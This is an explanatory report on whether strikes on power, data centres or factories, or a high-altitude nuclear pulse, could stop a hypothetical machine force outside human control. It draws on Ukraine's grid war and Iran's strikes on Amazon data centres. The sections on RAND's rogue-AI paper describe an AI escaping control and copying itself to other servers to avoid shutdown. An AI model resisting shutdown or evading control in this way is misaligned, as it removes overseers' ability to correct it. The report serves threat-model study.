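# Could Bombing or Nuclear Weapons Stop a Robot Uprising?

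## What a robot force needs, and what an attack on it would have to achieve

In a robot uprising, machines that people built begin to act together against people, who can no longer switch them off or give them orders. The idea is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill nearly everyone. No such uprising has happened, but researchers who study the risks of AI now treat parts of the scenario as a planning problem. In almost any conversation about it, someone soon suggests bombing the power stations and factories, because robots need electricity to run and factories to build them.

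Nobody has fought a war against a robot force, so whether such an attack would work is an open question. The evidence is indirect and comes from bombing campaigns against human enemies, breakdowns of robot fleets, tests on electronics, and models of how quickly machines could build more machines.

### Two popular answers

BBC Focus' *How can we stop robots rising up against the human race?*, an undated answer to a reader of the British science magazine, argues that people could probably defeat a robot army by controlling its access to recharging points, because battery technology has not kept up with the enormous growth in computing power over fifty years. It also describes the best robots as struggling to walk over uneven ground, which is now out of date. A photograph published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, shows a robot setting off in a Beijing half marathon in 2026.

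The point about batteries still holds, since even a robot that runs well needs charging. But the answer depends on humans controlling the chargers. If the robots already hold thousands of them, destroying those chargers or the power supply behind them would be a much bigger job than keeping robots away from a charger.

In *Robot Apocalypse*, from the xkcd column "What If?", Randall Munroe supposes that every existing machine turns on humanity tomorrow, with no improvement in technology. Laboratory robots crash into doors, and factory robots can't leave their places. Military drones are dangerous, but they soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many never get out of the hangar. Munroe suggests that nuclear weapons could hurt the robots more than the people, because a nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces damaging voltages in wires and electronics.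 The effect is much stronger from an explosion in the upper atmosphere, and he suggests that a few lucky shots there could wipe out the machines almost completely, even if civilisation had already fallen.

Munroe's essay is comic, and he disclaims any expertise, but he observes that people and computers tend to be in the same places. He uses this to argue that the machines can't hit humans without hitting themselves. The same argument applies to humans attacking the machines.

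### Three bases, and three things "cripple" can mean

In this report, the opponent is a machine force, meaning robots, drones and the software directing them, acting together outside human control. Such a force needs three bases to keep going. Power is the electricity or fuel that moves the robots and runs the computers. Computing is the hardware that runs the directing software, either inside each robot or in a data centre, a building full of networked computers. Manufacturing is the factories that make the robots and their parts, including spares.

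People who propose bombing one of these bases usually say that it would cripple the robots, which could refer to three different aims. An attacker might want to stop the robots immediately, so that they no longer move or shoot. The attacker might instead want to weaken them, leaving fewer in action or making them slower or less well coordinated. Or the attacker might want to prevent lost robots from being replaced.

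A strike can achieve one of these and miss the others. Suppose a force has 100,000 robots, loses 10,000 a month to fighting and breakdowns, and builds 12,000 a month. If bombers destroyed every factory in one night, replacement would end, but all 100,000 robots would still be working, and at the same rate of loss the force would last another ten months. If half the factories' output survived, the force would shrink by only 4,000 a month and last more than two years.

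If bombers instead cut the power to every charging point but missed the factories, which have their own generators, the robots would stop as their batteries ran down. The factories would keep building new robots, but these would sit idle until people or machines restored the power.

How much destroying the factories matters depends on how fast the force uses up its machines. A driverless taxi can work for years, but an attack drone that explodes on its target works only once. A force made of such drones would last only until its stockpile ran out, so preventing replacement would come close to stopping it.

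### The four conditions

The case for bombing, whichever base and whichever aim, rests on four conditions.

- *Dependence*: the machine force needs the base. Bombing a data centre does little to robots that compute their decisions on board.
- *Reach*: humans can find and destroy enough of the base. How much is "enough" depends on the aim, and on what the surviving fraction can still support.
- *Time*: the machines can't rebuild the base too soon. A blackout of three days is useful if humans can finish the fight in two.
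- *Balance*: humans lose less than the machines do.

All four conditions must hold for the same strike on the same base. A planner who thought each was 70% likely, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of success at about 24%.

The four requirements aren't really independent. Spreading a force's factories over many small workshops makes them both harder to find and quicker to replace, so an attack that fails on reach would tend to fail on time too. Reach also conflicts with balance, because the widest strikes have the best chance of hitting everything but do the most harm to people who depend on the same electricity grid. Much of the disagreement about bombing robots is about this trade-off. A proposal that mentions only the robots' need for electricity addresses just one of the four requirements.

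The available weapons differ in what they damage and over how large an area. Conventional bombing destroys particular buildings or pieces of equipment with ordinary explosives delivered by aircraft, missiles or drones. A nuclear explosion on a target destroys everything around it by blast and heat, and can spread radioactive fallout well beyond. A nuclear explosion high above the target leaves the buildings standing but sends an electromagnetic pulse over a very large area. The pulse's effects on electronics are hard to predict.

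### The robots of late 2026

The world had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, with more than 600,000 newly installed that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' annual count, *World Robotics 2026*, as reported in *Robotics Advances, Leaders Take Center Stage* (2026). MERICS notes that in China, by far the largest market, most are fixed machines that each do a single job. Anyone can still escape them by leaving the room, as Munroe joked.

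Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing quickly. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The firm expected the year's total to pass 50,000. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to more than 38,000, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most of the recent growth came from robots that greet, guide or serve the public. One manufacturer expects to have about 1,000 of them in a chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still on trial, and MERICS quotes a judgement that those at work in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

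Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the nearest thing to a large fleet of free-moving machines among the public. The world total reached 8,000 in 2025, spread over about 20 cities, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles*. It has grown a good deal since, and four operators alone now have more than 11,000 cars. Waymo, the American leader, has about 4,000 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September and its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), a Chinese business report. The news report *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* put Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, at roughly 3,000 earlier in the year.

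Military drones are made in far larger numbers. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At that rate, Ukraine makes as many drones in a day and a half as the whole world shipped humanoid robots between January and September. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million for 2026 in an interview (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*). He counted only first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, and left out bombers and interceptors. Both men have reasons to quote large numbers in wartime, but even half of Zelensky's figure would be 5 million drones a year.

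Ground robots are now routine at the front as well. Ukrainian units logged a record 31,398 missions with them in October, more than four times January's number, and the vast majority were simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Operators still steer many of these robots remotely, but that may be changing. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) presents as a world first a mission on which, according to Ukrainian soldiers, a ground robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention. Even then, soldiers had scanned the whole route with a laser beforehand to give the robot a three-dimensional model of it.

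People build, power and repair all of these machines. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but depot workers vacuum them and plug them in, and remote staff step in when they block traffic, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). When Pony.ai shares a fleet with partners, a local company manages and maintains it, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). In the research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, multipliercg describes today's AI systems in general, however capable, as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".

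So if the robots of 2026 rebelled, the depot staff could stop most of them by stopping work, and no bombing would be needed. Bombing becomes a serious question only for a force that has captured, tricked or hired the people it depends on, or for one that no longer needs people, what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. The note by multipliercg lists what a "robot army" would technically require as a question that still needs research. Its candidates include long periods of unattended work, self-repair and swarm coordination.

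### Why a RAND analyst set ordinary bombing aside

The most direct expert treatment of such an opponent is Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), published by RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. The paper considers an AI system that has escaped human control, is spreading or has already spread around the world, and threatens human survival or the continuity of the American government. It assumes the system can function without human maintainers, so withdrawing its staff would not stop it.

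Vermeer examined three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or deprive it of computing power. Each had to be able to reach the whole world, and the United States had to be able to carry it out alone and at short notice. Vermeer left out strikes on power or computing infrastructure because, according to a footnote, an "initial, cursory examination" had suggested they would be difficult to scale up worldwide.

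That footnote deserves only a little weight, because Vermeer was deciding what to cover in a short paper and gives no count of targets or estimate of how many a campaign could destroy. The objection is also only about reach, and Vermeer does not suggest that a rogue AI could do without electricity or computers. Vermeer thinks local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. Where humans can identify specific targets, Vermeer thinks cutting off a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

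To eradicate a rogue AI program, an attack would have to find every copy, or at least every copy that could start the trouble again, and some may be out of reach. Joshua Keating explained in Vox that leading AI models already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue system trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any server it could use. Vermeer complained to Keating that when such scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

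A robot force is in one way an easier target than software alone. Its software may be able to cross the world in minutes, but its bodies and the factories that make them can't. Vermeer's footnote mentions power and computing but not factories. Reaching the targets could be less of an obstacle with factories, at least while robot production still depends on a few large ones.

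## Power: batteries, fuel and power stations

Robots that charge from a power station keep running after it is bombed, because each one runs on the energy in its own battery or fuel tank. A power station, generator or solar panel only refills that store. Once the store runs out, the robots need something other than the grid to charge from.

### What a robot carries

A robot's endurance is the energy it stores divided by the power it draws. A 2 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery lasts four hours in a robot that draws 500 watts.

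Real humanoids come close to this. The American robot maker Figure says in its announcement *F.03 Battery Development* that the Figure 03 humanoid has a 2.3 kWh battery, which runs the robot for five hours. That is an average draw of about 460 watts, roughly a fifth of what an electric kettle uses. The battery charges at 2 kilowatts (kW), so a full charge takes a little over an hour.

Hard work shortens these times. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), a brochure for the company's Atlas humanoid, lists four hours of battery life but only two with heavy lifting. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* explains that makers can't simply fit a bigger battery, because a human-shaped body has little room for one and has to balance its weight on two legs.

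Spare batteries are an easier way to gain time. Atlas walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes, and a flat battery takes an hour and a half to recharge. With two batteries, a robot could work around the clock as long as the charger had power. A depot with ten charged spares for each robot could continue light work for nearly two days after the charger lost power.

These figures are for a robot that runs continuously. A Figure 03 that worked one hour a day and switched off in between could make a single charge last most of a week, though standby use would shorten that. A blackout would therefore stop an ongoing attack much sooner than it would drain a force in hiding. It would have even less effect on single-use attack drones that were already charged.

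### When the grid fails

The next layer is the fuelled generator, which runs only as long as its fuel lasts. A diesel generator gets roughly 3 kWh of electricity from a litre, slightly more than enough to recharge a Figure 03 once. A hundred of these robots working around the clock would use about 370 litres a day, so a 1,000-litre tank would keep them going for just under three days before more fuel had to be delivered.

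Fuel deliveries can continue during a long bombing campaign, as they have in Ukraine, where Russia has bombed the electricity grid since 2022. Russian forces destroyed fuel depots across the country and prevented Ukraine from building up large reserves, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW. But traders kept bringing in fuel from many foreign suppliers. Petrol and diesel imports reached nearly a million tonnes a month in December 2025 and January 2026, and OSW thinks they rose mainly because people were running generators during the blackouts.

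A machine force at war with all of humanity couldn't buy diesel, so it would need its own oil wells, refineries and tankers. Refineries are large and few, and Allied bombers severely damaged Germany's fuel supply in 1944 by attacking similar plants.

Local solar power needs no deliveries. A 400-watt panel that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day produces 2 kWh, enough to charge a robot about once and run it for four hours. A robot working around the clock would need six such panels, plus batteries for the night.

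Solar charging is much slower in winter. The water utility in Mykolaiv, in southern Ukraine, has 38 kW of solar panels and a 205 kWh battery. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026), an analysis for the research group Green Deal Ukraina, reports that the utility's pumps kept running through a blackout of about 12 hours on 14 January 2026. But between 5 and 15 January the panels produced only 344 kWh, about 17% of what the site used, and the battery depended on the grid for much of its charge. The panels' output was equivalent to about 50 minutes a day at full power. At that rate, a 400-watt panel would need six days to recharge a robot with a 2 kWh battery.

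Robots use very little electricity by the standards of a national grid. The more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would together draw about 17 megawatts (MW) at Figure's rate. Ukraine added about 900 MW of small generators during the winter of 2025–26, enough to run nearly two million such robots. A bombing campaign could black out a country's cities and still leave far more electricity than a robot army needs to move around, provided the robots could get at it. But factories and data centres need much more power, and they need it all in one place.

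### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

The best evidence on how a power system stands up to bombing comes from Ukraine, which has been repairing its grid under attack for more than four years. Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that operators could call on when needed. It lost 19 GW in the first year to occupation, destruction and damage, and new strikes in spring 2024 left it with 12 GW, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). By October 2025, repairs and new equipment had raised expected capacity to 17.6 GW, close to the 18 GW Ukraine needs at the peak of a cold winter.

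The winter of 2025–26 was Ukraine's hardest so far. In 2025 Russia attacked the country's energy infrastructure 4,500 times, with 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to energy ministry figures in *Energy System Resilience*, the IEA's study of how Ukraine coped. OSW reports that Russia aimed another 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at sites of the grid operator Ukrenergo alone between 1 January and 24 February 2026.

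The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported in March that the attacks had damaged more than 9 GW of generating capacity since October, which OSW puts at more than half of what had been available before the winter. Repair crews had partly restored 3.5 GW. Stubbe and colleagues estimate that working conventional capacity fell to between 10.5 and 12 GW, against the peak demand of about 18 GW. Their estimate is higher than the 8.6 GW left by subtracting 9 from 17.6, presumably because crews were repairing some units while Russia was damaging others.

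The shortage caused long, irregular blackouts for households. In January, some areas, including parts of Kyiv, had no electricity for 17 hours a day or more, according to the IEA. In a daily survey used by Stubbe and colleagues, outages averaged almost 12 hours on 8 February, but less than two hours by late February and early March. Some outages lasted more than 24 hours.

In earlier winters, Russia had spread its strikes across Ukraine, aiming to cause rolling blackouts and eventually collapse the whole grid. In 2025–26 it concentrated on major cities, above all Kyiv, and tried to wreck their heating as well as their electricity supply. Stubbe and colleagues think it aimed to cause a humanitarian crisis.

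Russia also struck the same sites repeatedly. In September 2025, 19 drones severely damaged a power plant that Ukraine had recently rebuilt after its destruction in 2024. The IEA describes a newer tactic of hitting a site twice in quick succession, which endangers repair crews. More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Repeated strikes matter because a single one often disables a site only briefly. OSW notes that most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and that crews can usually repair the damage within about half a day. The lasting damage comes mainly from missiles, especially the ballistic missiles that only Ukraine's scarce Patriot interceptors can stop.

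Russia has continued to attack Ukraine's power grid. Strikes on 13 October 2026 significantly damaged 26 energy sites and cut power to at least 600,000 people, according to President Zelensky's figures in *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). In November the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions, according to *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (UA.News, 2026), though some of those households may well have lost it more than once. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by 4 December the grid operator had extended round-the-clock schedules of power cuts to most regions, and the energy minister was accusing Russia of targeting repair crews.

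### Why the grid bent without collapsing

On any electricity grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If several power stations go offline and demand stays the same, the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, other stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse, and the failure can spread across the country within minutes. Operators try to prevent this by disconnecting some customers first. Ukraine's rolling blackouts were partly meant to protect the grid in this way, but they didn't always work. On 31 January 2026, a chain of failures spread through seven regions and into Moldova.

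Ukraine's grid survived the early attacks partly because it had far more capacity than it needed. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) lists this spare capacity among the main reasons for the grid's resilience, along with connections to the European grid, foreign aid and a much improved ability to repair damage. By the winter of 2025–26 most of the spare capacity was gone, so the other factors mattered more.

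OSW estimates that electricity imports covered about 20% of consumption in the winter months. Crews often repaired transmission equipment within hours or days, using parts they had stockpiled. Demand also fell, and much of the drop came from factories that the war had destroyed or closed.

The roughly 900 MW of new small generators covered only about an eighth of the 7 GW shortfall in mid-January, but they mattered more locally. Stubbe and colleagues describe how 12.5 MW of small units in Zaporizhzhia allowed the city's large boiler plants to run without the grid at the coldest times. Hospitals used solar panels and batteries for the same purpose, and one in Zhytomyr can run its intensive care unit and operating theatres for several hours on 30 kWh of storage.

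The war in Ukraine suggests that a robot army's power supply would be harder to destroy if it came from many small generators instead of a few large ones. According to the IEA, Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralised generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity, which is spread over many small sites. Small sites are harder to find, especially new ones that don't appear on old maps, and a crew can replace a broken solar panel without shutting down the ones around it.

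But the 7% partly reflects Russia's priorities, not just how hard small generators are to hit. An attacker with a limited number of missiles will choose a large power station over a small rooftop generator. If small generators had supplied most of Ukraine's electricity, Russia would have had more reason to attack them.

Small generators also take time and organisation to put to use. Bondarenko (2026) reports in *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* that a former head of Ukrenergo considers the government's programme a failure in practice, despite record growth in renewable generation. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine's summary of the IEA's latest advice to Ukraine, quickly connecting generators that are already in the country would bring one of the biggest gains available this winter. A shortage of skilled staff slows this work. People interviewed for a Green Deal Ukraina study put the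 gap at 25–30% of the workforce at critical sites, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

Forecasts for the current winter suggest that the size of a power shortage depends heavily on whether the attacker keeps going. The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects a maximum shortage of 2.57 GW if the weather is moderate and Russia does no significant new damage to generation. The maximum rises to 5.67 GW with heavier attacks, and to 6.67 GW with severe cold as well, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW* reports. Ukraine would be short of electricity for 8% of the hours in the mildest case and 68% with heavier attacks. In mid-March 2026, when the weather had warmed, households already had some days without restrictions.

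Over five winters, the campaign has caused great hardship but hasn't permanently cut off the supply. It hasn't stopped Ukraine's robots either. They carried out a record number of ground missions in October 2026, the same month Russia hit those 26 energy sites.

### How far the comparison goes

Ukraine had help that a machine force might not have. By the end of the winter, it could import up to 2.45 GW of electricity from its neighbours. The energy ministry also counted 114 shipments of equipment from foreign partners, totalling 1,713 tonnes. Lithuania sent two large transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries had inherited the same voltages from the Soviet grid. Much of the other donated equipment needed extra engineering work first. If every country were fighting the machines, the machines would have to make or capture such equipment.

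Ukraine also had air defences, although it was short of interceptors. The same number of missiles and drones as Russia fired would do more damage to a force with no air defences. A machine force might have some, since it could use captured weapons or build interceptor drones.

Nuclear power made a bigger difference. Three nuclear plants provided 7.7 GW, about half of Ukraine's generating capacity before the winter, and they were the only kind of power station that Russia largely spared. Humans fighting a machine force might also spare captured nuclear plants, to avoid releasing radiation. Bombing the grid around them is risky too because, as Global Rift points out, a reactor needs outside power to keep it cool even after it has shut down. Humans could therefore be least willing to attack the plants that give the machines the most electricity.

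A machine force would be better placed than Ukraine in other ways. Ukraine had to divide its remaining electricity among homes, hospitals, water pumps and an army, but a machine force could cut off everyone else and keep all the surviving supply. The roughly 11 GW Ukraine had left in January could keep more than 20 million humanoids running. Robots also wouldn't need heated homes, so power cuts wouldn't put pressure on them the way cold flats do on a population and its government.

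Knowledge of the targets could favour either side. Russia knew Ukraine's grid well because much of it dated from the Soviet period. Humans would know even more about a grid they had built and then lost to the machines, but much less about anything the machines had added since.

### Ten power stations or a hundred thousand solar arrays

Two hypothetical machine forces each have a million robots that draw 500 watts around the clock, so each force needs 500 MW. The first gets it from ten 50 MW power stations. The second gets it from 100,000 solar arrays of 24 kW. With five hours of full sun a day, each array powers ten robots. Arrays of this size are within the range that Ukrainian households install, which *Ukraine's Energy Sector in 2025* (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026) gives as 5 to 30 kW.

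Destroying nine of the ten stations would cut the first force's electricity by 90%. Without generators or spare batteries, most of its robots would stop within about four hours of their last charge. The remaining station could still keep 100,000 robots working full time, or the whole million working for a little over two hours a day. The attack would therefore be enough if humans only needed to weaken the force, but not if they needed to stop it.

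To do the same to the second force, humans would have to destroy 90,000 arrays. Russia used about 52,000 missiles and drones against Ukraine's energy system in 2025. Even if each had destroyed an array, and the machines had replaced none, nearly half the arrays would have been left. The arrays would be fairly easy to find, since solar panels have to face the sky, but there would be too many to hit one by one. Only a weapon that damages a very large area at once could destroy enough of them.

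Weather alone could cut the solar force's electricity by about five-sixths. With as little sun as Mykolaiv had in January, each array would support fewer than two robots instead of ten. The robots could survive by working less, or the force could spread its arrays over both hemispheres. To carry ten robots through the 19 hours without full sun, each array would also need about 95 kWh of batteries, and the robots' own batteries hold only 20 kWh in total.

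Small arrays are also poorly suited to supplying anything large. A factory that draws 50 MW would need the combined output of 10,000 of them, connected by cables and transformers. Green Deal Ukraina's *Ukraine's energy resilience playbook* finds that strikes on a few important points in a centralised grid can cut off supply even when plenty of generating capacity is intact, and this network would have the same weakness. A factory or data centre with its own power station avoids the long cables, but the power station is itself a large target. Against a force like this, bombers could probably cut power to the factories long before they could deprive the existing robots of it.

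## Computers: central control and control on board the robot

A robot with a charged battery still needs a computer to decide what it does next. That computer may be inside the robot or in a data centre on another continent, and many robots use both. The effect of a strike on the data centre depends on which decisions the robot can make without it.

### Three ways to control a robot

Under *remote steering*, a distant computer or person makes the decisions and sends them over a radio or internet link. The robot sends back what its cameras see and moves as instructed. Ukraine's first-person-view drones mostly work like this. Destroying the control centre disables, within seconds, every robot it steers. Each robot then follows whatever routine its makers provided for a lost signal, such as standing still or returning to base, and a drone without such a routine will probably crash. Jamming the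 radio or shutting down the internet works just as well, because it cuts the link.

Under *remote help*, the robot makes ordinary decisions itself and contacts a centre when it meets a problem it can't resolve. Waymo's robotaxis work this way. If the centre disappears, each robot carries on until it meets such a problem. A robot that needs help once a day on average would last about a day. In unfamiliar surroundings it might need help every few minutes, and the whole fleet would soon stop.

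A robot under full *on-board control* carries all the computing its task requires. Destroying the control centre does not immediately change what the robot does. It follows its last orders until it completes them or events make them useless.

A single machine can combine these arrangements. The Ukrainian ground robot that drove itself along a route soldiers had scanned could have finished that trip without its headquarters, but it might have struggled to start a different one.

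### What fits inside a robot

Walking robots have to do some of their computing on board, even if their orders come from elsewhere. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and the reply take at least a tenth of a second. That is fast enough for an order to search a building, but a robot that is losing its balance needs a correction much sooner.

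On-board computers can now interpret instructions and control household tasks, as well as keep a robot upright. Figure's control software, Helix, runs on processors inside its humanoid robots. In the version introduced in February 2025, a neural network with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) interprets camera images and spoken instructions several times a second. A much smaller network turns the result into movements 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure showed a robot using a later version of Helix to empty and refill a dishwasher without human help. The task took about four minutes and included walking around the kitchen. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced a robot model that needs no network connection and can adapt to a new task after 50 to 100 demonstrations.

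These are companies' own demonstrations, and success with a dishwasher doesn't show that a robot could operate on a battlefield. The most capable AI models of late 2026 are also far too large to run on a robot's processor. A robot force that lost its data centres would therefore keep its physical skills but be much less able to work out what to do in situations that were new to its on-board models.

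War gives designers a strong reason to let machines make decisions on board. Jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot, so manufacturers have added software that keeps the drone heading for its target after the pilot loses the video. A robot force that expected humans to bomb its data centres would have the same reason to put as much of its computing as it could on board the robots.

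### Two robotaxi fleets that stopped

Late on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and couldn't move. A traffic police officer said the failure affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Four weeks later, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China had since suspended new robotaxi licences.

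A hundred cars that share software and servers can all stop at the same moment by accident, which would hardly ever happen with a hundred taxi drivers. But the Wuhan failure is weak evidence about what a bomb would do, because the police spoke only of a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day. The cars may have lost contact with a data centre, but a faulty update could have had the same result. The failure was also limited, since 100 cars would be about 3% of Apollo Go's fleet of roughly 3,000.

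The failure in San Francisco is better documented, because Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights across it. Waymo's battery-powered cars kept driving. Their software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for a response added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

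A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose 50 staff can each answer one query a minute, and the cars send 60 queries a minute. The backlog grows by ten a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new query takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Each stationary car may also block others, which then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that day. Smith also pointed out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

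Waymo's need for remote staff was easy to overlook on an ordinary day, but it became serious when thousands of unusual situations arose at once. A war would produce such situations constantly, so a robot force that relied on remote help could be much more fragile than its peacetime record suggested.

This dependence can shrink quickly, however. Three days after the power cut, Waymo was sending its cars an update with information about regional outages so they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The company said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

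A hostile robot force probably wouldn't stop as completely as robotaxis do when they fail. It makes sense for a taxi to stop when unsure, because a stationary car usually does less harm than a moving one that has misjudged the road. A hostile force could instead set its robots to act on their best guess, accepting that some would crash or shoot at their own side. If it could easily replace the robots it lost, it might barely slow down.

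### What a force loses first

Robots' on-board decisions are mostly those that take fractions of a second, such as how to keep balance, avoid a wall or aim at a target. Coordination, or deciding which robot goes where, takes minutes or hours. Planning a campaign takes longer, as does learning, in which a centre collects experience from the whole force to improve the software. A data centre does most of this slower work, so losing it stops planning, coordination and learning before it stops local action.

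If bombers destroyed the data centre serving 1,000 robots that were holding a town, robots with on-board control would still patrol their streets and attack anyone they found there. But without the centre to coordinate them, two groups might search the same building while no robot watched the bridge, and robots might queue at one charger while another stood empty three streets away. A week later, the townspeople might discover that the robots mistake a certain kind of painted wall for a dead end. The robots would keep making this mistake because the centre could no longer detect the pattern, retrain the model and send every robot a correction overnight.

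This kind of strike weakens a robot force more over time but does not stop it. It would help most if humans were ready to attack while the robots were badly coordinated. Without such an attack, the robots might keep operating until their batteries ran out.

Robots within radio range of each other could also recover some local coordination by sharing what they see and having one of them take charge of a small group. They probably couldn't plan a whole campaign this way.

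Destroying a data center may not stop the program that ran in it, because a robot force could start a surviving copy elsewhere. But a large model needs enough hardware to run, so a strike's success depends mainly on how much computing capacity is left.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first real evidence of how data centres withstand bombing comes from the Gulf. In early March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and a strike near a site in Bahrain damaged its infrastructure, according to Amazon's statement in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

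Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, prepare for fires and power cuts by grouping several data centres in one region so that each can take over from another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this plan failed because the attack disabled two of the UAE's three data centres at once. Several large banks reported outages, payment companies had trouble, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down.

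Amazon told its customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific region. Some had to wait because local law required them to keep their data inside the country, but a machine force would have no reason to obey such laws.

The buildings took far longer to recover than the computing work that had moved out of them. Amazon later said that restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Fire and shock waves had damaged delicate equipment, sprinklers had flooded some of it, and a worldwide chip shortage made replacements hard to get. Iran attacked again a few weeks after the first strike, hitting the Bahrain site, and the last reported strike came in early April. Some customers' programs still ran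 normally throughout.

Other data centres came under fire in the same war. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reports that an Oracle site in Dubai was damaged about a month after the first attacks. According to a Georgia Tech article, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March.

These results are encouraging for an attacker. The sites were easy to hit because, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), their operators had protected them against intruders but not against drones or missiles. The damage also took Amazon months to repair, whereas Ukrainian crews can usually repair drone damage to the electricity grid within about half a day.

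But Iran hit one region, and the rest of Amazon's network kept working. To keep a machine force from moving its software in the same way, humans would have to destroy or disconnect the other regions first. Remotely steered robots would respond more slowly if the software moved further away from them, but the extra delay would hardly matter for planning and learning.

The strikes are also weak evidence of how much robots would depend on data centres, since no known robot force relied on those buildings. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of its supposed support for American military activities. But Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that it is not publicly known whether American military computing was affected. In the same article, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, suggests that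 drone wars could spread to other regions or even worldwide as each side attacks the distant centres that control the other's machines.

### Proposals to bomb AI data centres

Before Iran carried out such attacks, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discussed using them against a country that tries to build an AI better than humans in every area that matters strategically. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), forecasts that the country's rivals would fear for their survival and stop it by force. The rivals would start with cyberattacks on data centres and might go on to bomb the computing and power infrastructure used to train the AI.

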